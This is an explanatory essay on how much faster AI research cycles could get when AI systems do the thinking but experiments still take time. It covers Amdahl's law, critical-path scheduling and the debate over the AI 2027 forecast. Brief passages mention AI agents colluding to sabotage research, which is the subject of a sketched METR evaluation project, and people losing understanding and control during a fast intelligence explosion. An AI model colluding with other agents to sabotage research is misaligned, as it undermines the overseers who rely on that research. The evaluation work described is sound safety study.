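# AI researcher thinking speed and experiment turnaround: how fast can the research cycle get?

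## The research cycle and where its time goes

AI research is mostly experimental. Researchers can't reliably work out on paper whether a new way of training a language model will beat the old one, so they train a model the new way, test it and compare the results. A research cycle runs from deciding on an experiment to understanding its result. Researchers spend part of each cycle thinking, which here includes writing code and interpreting results, and the rest waiting for computers to finish.

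AI systems have begun to do the thinking in AI research, and by some measures they do it ten or more times faster than people. But a training run that takes twelve hours on a cluster of chips takes that long whether a person or an AI system submitted it. People have argued since at least 2008 about how much faster research gets when the thinking speeds up but the experiments don't, and the answer affects how quickly AI could come to improve itself.

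### One cycle, hour by hour

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that her team lowers the learning rate too early. During training, a program feeds text through a model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little, many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and teams usually lower it as training goes on. At noon on Monday, she decides to test her idea. She picks a model small enough to train overnight and plans two training runs that differ only in when the rate falls, so she can compare the results.

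Writing the change takes her an hour, and finding the bug in it takes two more. At five she submits both runs to the company's shared pool of chips, where they queue behind other people's jobs and then train through the night. A script then evaluates both models on text that neither saw in training and on questions with known answers. The scores are ready at nine on Tuesday. She spends the morning checking whether the gap between the two models' scores is larger than chance would produce, and by noon she has reached a conclusion and can choose the next experiment.

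| Step | Thinking or waiting | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the experiment and design the comparison | Thinking | 2 |
| Write and debug the code | Thinking | 3 |
| Queue for chips | Waiting | 2 |
| Training runs | Waiting | 12 |
| Evaluation | Waiting | 2 |
| Read the results and work out what they mean | Thinking | 3 |

Her thinking time, meaning cognitive work done at human speed, is eight hours. The experiment turnaround, from submitting the job to having the result, is sixteen. These figures are only an illustration, and real experiments take anywhere from minutes to weeks. But OpenAI's announcement *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes it as common for research staff to launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning.

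Thinking and waiting are harder to separate than the table suggests. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers from the leading AI companies and others. It describes research scientists as the people who come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets how much computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and watch running experiments in case they crash. Watching experiments is thinking done during the wait. If a run crashes at two in the morning and nobody notices until nine, the turnaround grows by seven hours. An AI system that watches all night saves those hours without thinking any faster than a person. Coding also involves waiting, since programmers have to let their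 tests finish. Toner and colleagues also caution that there is little data on what AI research consists of, and no widely accepted breakdown of it, so any general split between thinking and waiting is a rough estimate.

The length of the wait depends partly on experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments. A company's other chips serve customers or run the AI systems that do the thinking. When experiment compute is short, jobs wait longer in the queue, so a researcher who finishes her code sooner may spend the time she saved waiting for her job to start.

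### How fast an AI researcher thinks

A company can get more thinking from an AI system by running it faster or by running more copies at once. Serial speed is how many times faster than a human one AI researcher works through a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the last. Copies are AI researchers working at the same time, and adding them increases total labour without making each researcher faster.

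*Superintelligence 5*, part of the notes for a 2014 reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares speeding up one person with adding more people. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Groups also lose time to communication, and they help only with work that splits into parts. A research cycle is hard to split because the code depends on the design and interpreting the results depends on every earlier step. Given enough chips, ten copies of a researcher could run ten learning-rate experiments at once, but each experiment would take just as long.

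Serial speed is usually measured by how many tokens of text a model produces per second. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produces 62.2 tokens a second, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.1*. The firm measured 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These rates are roughly 2,400 to 2,800 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the models produce words sixteen to nineteen times as fast as a person talking.

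Much higher speeds are available, but in limited supply. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as fourteen times its standard speed. At that top speed, it writes more than two hundred times faster than a person speaks. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported that it passed 1,000 tokens a second in June 2026 with a trillion-parameter model (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026). Both services opened only to selected customers, and Xiaomi's trial lasted two weeks.

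Time per task is a better guide to serial speed in research than these ratios, because it also reflects how many steps a model needs. The ratios can't be read directly as serial speed because people think faster than they talk, and models often write out long chains of reasoning that an expert would skip. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 19.2 minutes per task on its highest effort setting and 9.4 minutes on the next one down, although it produces text at nearly the same rate on both. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures imply a standard speed for Sol of about 54 tokens a second, the same as Astra's measured rate, so Astra's shorter time probably came almost entirely from taking fewer steps.

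Even time per task can understate how long a model takes. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates it as the number of tokens a model produces divided by its speed, which leaves out the time the model spends waiting for programs to run. In the learning-rate experiment, that would exclude the test runs during debugging and the whole overnight run.

An AI researcher can also work more hours. A week has 168 hours and a person works perhaps 40 of them, so an AI researcher working at human speed would still put in about four times as many. Part of the gain comes from reading results as soon as they arrive. If a run finishes at three in the morning, a human researcher reads the results at nine, and a result that arrives on Friday evening can sit until Monday.

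In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected future AI systems to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running at once. He based the range on the models of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He noted that larger models tend to be slower and better chips make them faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out until then. The ordinary model speeds of 2026 fit that observation fairly well. The special fast modes depart from it and make the upper end of his range look attainable for research, even if much of the extra text is wasted.

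### Ten, thirty or a hundred times faster

Thinking in the learning-rate cycle takes eight hours at human speed, 48 minutes at ten times that speed, 16 minutes at thirty times, and less than five minutes at a hundred times. The sixteen hours from submission to scores do not change. The overall gain is usually expressed as a speed-up, the old duration divided by the new one. A speed-up means little unless we specify what got faster, because the same gain in thinking speed can produce different speed-ups for a single cycle, a project made of many cycles, and the interval between one generation of models and the next.

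OpenAI says that with Ultrafast its overnight loop is shortening to several iterations within a workday. The cycle in the table could not run that often, because a single wait in it is longer than a workday. A loop can speed up this much if its experiments are short, or if much of the night was spent on a model producing text. Some evaluations consist largely of a model writing answers to questions, so a faster model finishes them sooner. OpenAI gives no timings and was announcing a product, so the remark is weak evidence of how much of its research works this way, but it does show that part of the waiting can shrink along with the thinking.

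Technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early case that intelligence cannot remove the waits in research in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. Kelly was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human AI would quickly solve every technical problem, including how to build still smarter AI. He called the belief that intelligence alone can do this "thinkism". He argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years however clever the experimenter, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a "speed superintelligence", a mind like a human one but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and it would watch a dropped teacup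 fall for hours. One night of training runs would feel to it like eighteen years.

Amodei's essay approached the dispute by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He called this help the "marginal returns to intelligence" and compared it to the value of extra pilots, who add little to an air force that has run out of planes. The first limit he listed was the speed of the outside world. He added that science often needs many experiments in sequence, so a major project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce. He also thought that intelligence would find ways around such limits over time, for instance by inventing faster kinds of experiment. He expected AI to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because returns to intelligence diminish there too.

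The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a formal model around Amodei's question. In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good AI is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. When AI improves at tasks it already does, those tasks take up a smaller part of the research budget, and each further improvement adds less to the rate of progress. The model supports the general shape of Kelly's objection, but it measures progress per dollar instead of the calendar time Kelly used, so it doesn't show how long research would take.

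Kelly took his examples from biology and physics, but his argument is weaker for AI research because researchers have more control over how long an experiment takes. A cell divides at its own pace, whereas the length of a training run depends on the size of the model, the amount of text, the number of chips and the quality of the code. Researchers can change all of these, though doing so costs money or makes the result less informative. Kelly accepted that computers can speed up simulations, but he insisted that someone must then check the simulation against the slower real thing. In AI research, that means checking a small training run against a bigger one.

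The debate over how fast AI could do research was hypothetical for most of its history. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, and some models already run research cycles themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that guesses the next several tokens so that the main model can check them all in one pass. Better guesses let the main model produce text faster, so the AI was using research cycles to increase its own serial speed.

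The stakes are highest if gains like this compound. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, without additional hardware. Toner and colleagues warn that in a fast one, people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to notice and respond to what the new systems could do. The workshop's participants disagreed on how likely this is. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or a slower rise that levels off much earlier. The report's extreme scenarios depend on no persistent bottleneck emerging as AI takes over the work. Experiment turnaround is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck, because experiments still take time to run even when AI does all of the thinking.

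## How far faster thinking shortens one cycle

The learning-rate experiment takes eight hours of thinking and sixteen of waiting. At ten times human speed the cycle shrinks from 24 hours to 16.8, and at a hundred times to just under 16.1, so the second tenfold increase saves only 43 minutes. Three quantities determine the result for any cycle: the thinking time at human speed, $h$; the experiment turnaround, $w$; and the researcher's serial speed, $s$, which is 1 for a person. If each step has to wait for the one before it, the cycle lasts

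$$\frac{h}{s} + w$$

hours. A person needs $h + w$ hours, so the speed-up of the cycle is

$$\frac{h + w}{h/s + w}.$$

As $s$ grows, $h/s$ shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches $(h + w)/w$, which equals $1 + h/w$. This is the ceiling, the speed-up if thinking took no time at all. The learning-rate experiment has a ceiling of 1.5, and a researcher ten times faster than a person already gets 1.43. (If some tasks overlap, the times no longer simply add up, and the length of the project depends on which tasks hold up which others.)

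### Where extra speed stops paying

A researcher's thinking takes as long as the wait when $s = h/w$, because $h/s$ then equals $w$. At that speed, the cycle lasts $2w$ hours and the speed-up is $(h + w)/2w$, exactly half the ceiling. In the learning-rate experiment, that speed is half of human speed. A human researcher already thinks faster than that, which is why AI can shorten the cycle so little.

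Beyond the halfway point, waiting takes up most of the cycle, because the speed-up divided by the ceiling equals waiting's share of the current cycle, $w/(h/s + w)$. A team can therefore estimate how close it is to the ceiling by measuring how much of its current cycle is waiting. If waiting takes 90% of each cycle, the team already has 90% of the speed-up it could get from faster thinking, and even infinitely fast thinking would shorten its current cycle by only a tenth.

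Thinking 1% faster cuts thinking time by about 1% and leaves the wait unchanged, so the cycle shortens by about 1% times thinking's share of it. At human speed, thinking is a third of the learning-rate cycle, and an extra 1% of speed saves about five minutes. At thirty times human speed, an extra 1% saves only ten seconds. The saving never quite reaches zero, so a company has to decide when a further increase in speed costs more than it is worth.

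### Half an hour, eight hours or a week

Cycles that need the same amount of thinking can have very different maximum speed-ups. The table shows the speed-up for three cycles that each need 16 hours of thinking (two working days) and differ only in experiment turnaround.

| Turnaround | Speed-up at $s$ = 10 | At $s$ = 30 | At $s$ = 100 | Ceiling | Serial speed that reaches half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
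| Half an hour | 7.9 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 33 | 32 |
| 8 hours | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 160 hours | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Going from thirty to a hundred times human speed saves 22 minutes in every row. With a half-hour experiment, that cuts the cycle from 62 minutes to 40. With an eight-hour experiment, it cuts the cycle by about 4%, and with one that takes most of a week, the saving is too small to notice.

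Most research mixes cycles of different lengths. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company in which each team does one small training run a week, and its members do much smaller runs in between to test and debug their code. The best ideas then move on to larger runs.

Suppose a project needs twenty of the half-hour experiments in a row, followed by one that takes 160 hours, and each requires 16 hours of thinking at human speed. A person working without a break would need 506 hours, and a researcher who thinks thirty times faster would need 181. The project's speed-up is 2.8, although twenty of its 21 cycles became sixteen times faster. The formula has to be applied to the project's total thinking and waiting times, because averaging the speed-ups of the cycles would give about 15, which is far too high. The long cycle takes about a third of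 the project's time at human speed and nearly nine tenths at thirty times human speed.

### Nights and weekends

The formula counts every hour equally, as if people worked day and night. In practice, an experiment that runs while they are off work uses none of their working time. A run that starts at 5 p.m. can last 16 hours without keeping anyone waiting, and one that starts at that time on a Friday can last 64. An AI researcher can work through nights and weekends, so these runs do keep it waiting. At thirty times human speed, it could do twelve working weeks' worth of human thinking during the overnight run and nearly a working year's worth during the weekend run.

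Timesheets are therefore a poor guide to the maximum speedup from faster thinking. A person who works from nine to five might spend Monday preparing the eight-hour experiment from the table, run it overnight and spend Tuesday on the results. Her timesheet would show sixteen hours of thinking and no waiting. An AI researcher that thinks thirty times faster would still have to wait eight hours for the result, so it could not finish thirty times sooner.

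It is better to compare cycles per calendar week. On this schedule, she completes two and a half. An AI researcher that works around the clock and thinks thirty times as fast completes almost twenty, which is 7.9 times as many. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of 2.8, and faster thinking happens to account for another 2.8.

Working nights and weekends helps more when thinking takes up more of the cycle. It raises the calendar speed-up for the half-hour experiment from 16 to about 67, if the person runs the experiment during the day and waits for it. For the 160-hour experiment, if the person spends a day preparing and another on the results, the speed-up rises only from 1.10 to 1.26, because the computers were already running through most of her nights and weekends.

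Published estimates of AI speed don't always separate these gains. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) describes AI researchers who are fifty times faster, but a factor of three of that comes from working around the clock. Using fifty as the serial speed in the formula and then adjusting again for nights and weekends would count the same hours twice.

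### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fifth of a program can't be sped up, the whole program can't run more than five times as fast. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against building computers from many processors that share the work. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads were housekeeping, or managing data, and that this part seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve it on a special-purpose machine but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to between five and seven times, however many processors worked on the rest.

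Amdahl's paper has no equations. The usual modern form, as in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), applies to any task in which a fraction $\tau$ runs $s$ times faster:

$$\frac{1}{1 - \tau + \tau/s}.$$

Thinking is the part of a research cycle that speeds up, so $\tau = h/(h + w)$. Substituting this and multiplying top and bottom by $h + w$ gives the speed-up formula for a cycle. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. Similarly, thinking thirty times faster makes a research cycle thirty times shorter only if turnaround also falls by a factor of thirty.

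Human work can also limit the speed of the cycle. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with many AI agents. The limit is the share of the work new enough to need human thought, and adding agents doesn't help with that share. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. Even a little human work can greatly reduce the speed-up of a short cycle. If a person must do one of the sixteen hours of thinking around the half-hour experiment, the ceiling on the speed-up falls from 33 to 11, and the speed-up at thirty times human thinking speed falls from 16 to about 8.

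Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, and Gustafson objected to this assumption in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three programs in which the sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work. With 1,024 processors, Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported more than 1,000 for each program. The researchers had made the problems bigger to suit the machine, as scientists usually do when they get a more powerful computer, and compared the running time with how long one processor would have needed for the bigger problem.

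A research team could do the same with the eight-hour experiment, keeping the cycle at 24 hours and using the extra speed to put 480 hours' worth of human thought into each experiment instead of sixteen. A person would need about twenty times as long to complete such a cycle. But this gain is in thinking, and results would still arrive once a day, so progress would speed up only if the extra thought led to better experiments or to learning more from each one.

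### The bet against Amdahl's law

A 2025 dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, centered on how much that extra thought helps. In *Takeoff Forecast*, written to support the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many times faster AI algorithms would improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. Their estimates were 5 times for an AI that matches the best human coders while working much faster, 25 times for one that matches the best researchers, and 2,000 times for superintelligence.

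In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that gains this large require nearly every part of AI research to speed up. The work includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and he expected some of it to be much harder for AI than the rest. In the discussion below the post, he imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, those ten would still take at least 1% of the original time, and progress could be at most a hundred times faster. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, at most 0.05% of the work could stay at its old speed, or about an hour in a working year.

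*Takeoff Forecast* already contained an answer to this kind of argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, at a company where carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. But if the AI chose experiments from which researchers learned ten times as much, progress could be far more than twice as fast without any experiment finishing sooner. The cycle formula leaves this out because it measures how often results arrive, not how valuable they are. Newman accepted that good choices could make up for some slow steps but doubted that they could make up for all of them. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only after it had mastered carrying them out.

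Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected companies to reallocate resources. They estimated that if a company gave its best team all of its experiment compute instead of a fifth, the team would go only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would have little important work to do while the team wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start its next experiment soon after the last one ended and go about five times faster. Their forecast for this stage still largely follows Amdahl's law, with coding about a hundred times faster but research only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

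The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman that an AI able to do the best researcher's whole job would, by definition, leave no thinking to be done at human speed. Even if it were only as good as a person at Newman's ten difficult activities, it would do them thirty times faster, raising the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had depended mainly on misunderstanding how broad the forecast's milestones were. He still expected a period in which AI would be incompetent at some necessary tasks, and he pointed out that a huge number of fast researchers who choose bad experiments might not be worth much.

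In Greenblatt's reply, the main obstacle is the wait for experiments. He expected pure mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster if the thousand best mathematicians became a thousand times faster and existed in a billion copies each, and he saw no reason Newman's argument would apply less to mathematics than to AI. Unlike pure mathematics, AI research needs computing power for experiments, so any argument for a limit would have to show that researchers can't get round a shortage of it. Greenblatt guessed that better choices and flawless execution could make the same computing power more than a hundred times as useful. Another commenter compared the sceptics to evolution doubting that humans could build an aeroplane in a thousand years. Humans managed it by ignoring every method that takes millions of years, and a fast AI might likewise ignore research methods that take months.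 Newman replied that quick experiments on small models could improve some aspects of AI but not others.

The two sides disagree about whether the amount of slow work needed for each unit of progress stays fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between serial and parallel work among the law's assumptions. Newman's limit holds only if each unit of progress keeps needing about as much slow work as it does now. The largest gains in *Takeoff Forecast* require that amount to fall almost as fast as progress speeds up. With the eight-hour experiment and its ceiling of 3, progress could become 25 times faster only if each cycle yielded at least eight times as much as before, and 2,000 times faster only if it yielded nearly 670 times as much. Even with half-hour experiments, the 2,000-fold figure would require about 61 times as much from each cycle. These figures assume the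 company doesn't also run more cycles at once.

Newman's later essay *When Decades Become Days* (2025) illustrates how a 2,500-fold speed-up could come from choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. He thought any one of these would be remarkable. All four are ways of getting more from experiments, so faster thinking would help mostly by making better thinking possible.

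Greenblatt and Lifland argued that large gains are plausible by imagining the opposite change. A company whose researchers were fifty times slower, fewer in number and less talented would surely achieve much less with the same total computing power, so they asked why much faster, better and more numerous researchers wouldn't achieve much more. With fixed proportions, the cycle formula shows that speeding researchers up changes the cycle much less than slowing them down. Making the researcher fifty times slower lengthens the eight-hour experiment's cycle by a factor of 34, while making the researcher fifty times faster shortens it by a factor of only 2.9. Slower thinking can lengthen the cycle indefinitely, but faster thinking can't shorten it below the eight hours the experiment takes to run.

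Greenblatt and Lifland considered a similar objection, that research may be like a wheat field, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubted that this describes AI research, because the computing power available to it had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either labour or computing power useless. They also imagined aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people. If the aliens assumed their own speed was close to the useful limit, they would badly underestimate human researchers.

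The aliens could avoid the mistake by looking at where their time goes. With the eight-hour experiment, they would spend 99% of the cycle thinking, and the formula would give them a ceiling of 101. People spend two thirds of it thinking and have a ceiling of 3, which is a reason to expect less from the next increase in speed. But an eight-hour wait suits people because they can run the experiment overnight and lose no working time. An AI researcher thirty times faster could do six working weeks of thinking in those eight hours, so it would have a strong reason to design a shorter experiment.

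## Critical paths through a research project

The steps of a research cycle happen one after another, so its length is the thinking time plus the waiting time. In a project, some tasks can happen at the same time. One engineer can clean the training data while another writes code and a batch of small training runs is in progress, and a delay to one of these tasks may not delay the project. To work out how much time faster thinking would save on a project, we need to know which tasks have to wait for which.

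### A project as a graph

Project planners draw a graph with one node for each task and an arrow from each task to every task that needs its result. The arrows can't form a loop, because tasks that waited for each other would never start. Computer scientists call this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

Suppose a team wants to test a new training method in small runs, then a medium run, then a large one. The durations below are invented. They are based on human thinking speed and don't account for nights and weekends.

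| Task | Kind | Days | Starts after | Earliest start (day) | Slack (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Design the method | Thinking | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| B: Write the baseline code | Thinking | 6 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C: Small runs | Waiting | 2 | A and B | 6 | 1 |
| D: Analyse the small runs | Thinking | 3 | C | 8 | 1 |
| E: Build the data pipeline | Thinking | 8 | A | 4 | 0 |
| F: Medium run | Waiting | 5 | D and E | 12 | 0 |
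| G: Analyse the medium run | Thinking | 2 | F | 17 | 0 |
| H: Large run | Waiting | 10 | G | 19 | 0 |
| I: Evaluate the large model | Waiting | 1 | H | 29 | 0 |
| J: Write up the results | Thinking | 2 | I | 30 | 0 |

A task can start once the last of the tasks before it has finished. If task $i$ starts on day $t_i$ and lasts $d_i$ days, the earliest start of task $j$ is

$$t_j = \max_i\,(t_i + d_i),$$

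taken over all the tasks $i$ that $j$ has to wait for. The medium run needs the small-run analysis, which ends on day 11, and the data pipeline, which ends on day 12, so it starts on day 12. The same rule, applied down the table, puts the end of the project on day 32.

Slack is how long a task can slip without delaying the project. The coding, the small runs and their analysis share one day of slack, so if the coding takes a day too long, the other two have none left. The remaining tasks, A-E-F-G-H-I-J, have no slack. They form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, and the project can't finish before they do.

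Morgan Walker of the chemical company duPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand Univac developed the method between December 1956 and February 1959 to schedule construction projects. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that they first called the critical path the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a similar method that the US Navy used to manage its Polaris submarine contracts.

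*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the first full test of the authors' scheduling method, on the construction of a $10 million plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The computer's schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and speeding up a few critical jobs would have saved another two months for 1% more in direct costs. Kelley and Walker thought a project manager without this information would probably have rushed every job, at many times the price. Making AI researchers think faster is similar to rushing every job, since it speeds up all their thinking, whether or not other work is waiting for it.

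### How the path moves

Faster thinking shortens six of the ten tasks in the example and leaves the other four alone. The critical path contains 16 days of thinking and 16 of waiting. The path through the small runs, B-C-D-F-G-H-I-J, contains 13 days of thinking and 18 of waiting, which makes it a day shorter at human speed. At serial speed $s$ the project lasts as long as the longer of the two:

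$$\max\left(\frac{16}{s} + 16,\ \frac{13}{s} + 18\right).$$

Both paths take 26.7 days at $s = 1.5$. Above that speed, the path through the small runs is critical because it contains two more days of waiting than the other path. The project takes 19.3 days at ten times human speed and 18 days if thinking takes no time.

The ceiling on the project's speed-up is therefore 32/18, or 1.78, because once thinking takes no time, the project lasts as long as its longest chain of waits. That chain is C-F-H-I, which includes a task that currently has slack. A manager who looked only at the current critical path, half of which is waiting, would overestimate the ceiling as 2. One who added up all the tasks, which take 43 days including 18 of waiting, would overestimate it as 2.4.

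An estimate of the ceiling based on the current critical path can be too high but never too low, because the waits on that path form only one chain among several, and the longest chain, which sets the ceiling, must be at least as long. An estimate based on shares of total work can be wrong in either direction. In this example it is too high because it counts the coding and the data pipeline as if the team did one after the other. In a project with ten week-long runs side by side, it could be far too low, because it would count ten weeks of waiting when the team waits for only one.

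### Which task to shorten next

The next table shows how many days the team would save if one task took no time and everything else stayed the same.

| Serial speed | Project (days) | Data pipeline | Small runs | Medium run | Analysis of medium run | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 |
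| Instant thinking | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The large run is the best step to shorten at every speed, followed by the medium run. If the team can't shorten either, the next best choice depends on how fast it thinks. At human speed, it is the two-day analysis of the medium run. The data pipeline takes four times as long, but removing it would save only one day because the medium run would still have to wait for the small-run analysis. At 1.5 times human speed, the pipeline and the small-run analysis finish together, so the team has to shorten both branches to start the medium run sooner. At ten times human speed, cutting the small runs from two days to one saves a day, while making thinking instant would save only 1.3 days.

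Extra speed is wasted on tasks with slack. At ten times human speed, the data pipeline could finish 1.7 days late without delaying the medium run, so an AI researcher could build it at 3.2 times human speed and the project would still take 19.3 days. The fastest models are in short supply, and a company could reserve them for critical tasks. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of AI agents, where every step adds to the cost but only the steps on the critical path affect how long the team takes.

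Kelley and Walker also considered cost when choosing which jobs to shorten. Their program found the cheapest way to shorten the critical path, reduced the time allotted to the jobs involved, and repeated the search once other jobs had become critical. Each further day saved usually cost more than the last, because the team had to speed up more jobs at once.

The longest waits in a research project may be for reviews and model access rather than for chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sketched a future METR project to test whether AI agents can work together to sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days but include only about eight hours of work by AI agents, not counting the evaluations they run, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten it by less than 1%. An AI company would spend fourteen days reviewing the findings before publication,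 and METR would wait ten days for access to an unreleased model. Kwa made up the durations, and he expected people to adapt, for instance by running several projects at once. Some organisations would also be under enormous competitive pressure to speed up their reviews.

### More researchers on the same graph

Computer scientists use the same kind of graph to study how much faster a program runs on many processors. The lecture notes *Parallel Computing* define a program's work, $T_1$, as the time one processor would need for all the tasks, and its span, $T_\infty$, as the length of the longest chain. With $p$ processors, the running time $T_p$ satisfies

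$$T_p \ge \frac{T_1}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad T_p \ge T_\infty.$$

The example has 43 days of work and a span of 32 days. For two workers, the first bound gives a minimum of 21.5 days and the second gives 32, so the project takes at least 32 days. Extra workers could speed it up by a factor of at most 1.34, which is the work divided by the span. Amdahl's law is a special case of this limit.

These bounds assume that a training run keeps a worker busy. In practice chips do the training, so a researcher working alone can build the data pipeline during the small runs and finish in 41 days. A second researcher would cut that to 32, and a third would have nothing useful to do. At ten times human speed, a single AI researcher finishes in 19.7 days, and a second copy saves only ten hours. High serial speed largely substitutes for a colleague here, because one fast researcher gets through the tasks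 almost as quickly as two would.

The same increase in serial speed therefore helps a small team more. Working at ten times human speed shortens the lone researcher's project by a factor of 2.1 and the pair's by a factor of 1.7. She gains more because at human speed some ready tasks had to wait until she was free, and those delays nearly disappear.

Extra researchers don't shorten the span, and neither do extra chips if each run takes as long as before. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that experiments have "serial depth". Too few chips can still make a project take longer than its span. Kelley and Walker's basic method ignored shortages of people and equipment, and one of their schedules needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available. Correcting the schedule lengthened the critical path by about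 20%. In AI research, one run may have to wait for another because both need the same chips, even if the graph allows them to overlap.

### Deep graphs and wide ones

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought that people arguing about how long the span is in real AI research had different mental pictures of the graph. Those who picture a deep, narrow graph expect Amdahl's law to leave almost no gain from faster workers. Others picture a wide graph, where anyone who can pay for the computing power can get around any slow step, and they guess at a fivefold gain. The commenter suggested building toy models to see how the ratio of width to depth changes the result.

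Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much. He preferred to look at how parallel AI research already is and what economists typically find when more people work on a problem. Under the harshest penalty for adding workers that he had heard of, fifty times as many workers would get about as much done as the original number working five times as fast. He thought toy models might be more useful for studying whether AIs coordinate better than people.

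A simple model clears up part of the disagreement. Suppose each experiment takes a day to prepare and a day to run, and the team needs all the results of one round before it can plan the next. In a narrow graph with one experiment per round, a round takes two days at human speed and 1.1 days at ten times human speed, a speed-up of 1.8. In a wide graph with eight experiments per round, one researcher takes eight days to prepare them and waits another day for the last result. At ten times human speed, the round takes 1.8 days instead of nine, a speed-up of 5.

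With eight human researchers, though, the wide round also takes two days, and its speed-up falls back to 1.8. This example assumes there are enough chips to run all eight experiments at once. A wider round gains more from faster thinking only when there are too few researchers to prepare its experiments in parallel. Depth alone doesn't change the speed-up either, because a hundred narrow rounds shrink by the same factor as one.

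This supports Greenblatt's preference for data, because the answer depends on how often experiments now wait for a researcher to prepare them. But data on current research describes the current critical path, and in the ten-task project that path stops being critical at only 1.5 times human speed. A forecast therefore also requires information about chains of waits that currently have slack.

Workarounds can change the result more than width does. Suppose the team could replace its ten-day large run with a three-day run and thirty days of thinking about how to extrapolate from the smaller model. At human speed this would take 33 days, so no human team would do it to save time. Above 4.3 times human speed, it is faster than the large run. At ten times, the project takes 15.3 days instead of 19.3, and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 1.78 to 2.9. These figures assume that such a workaround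 exists, which a toy model can't establish.

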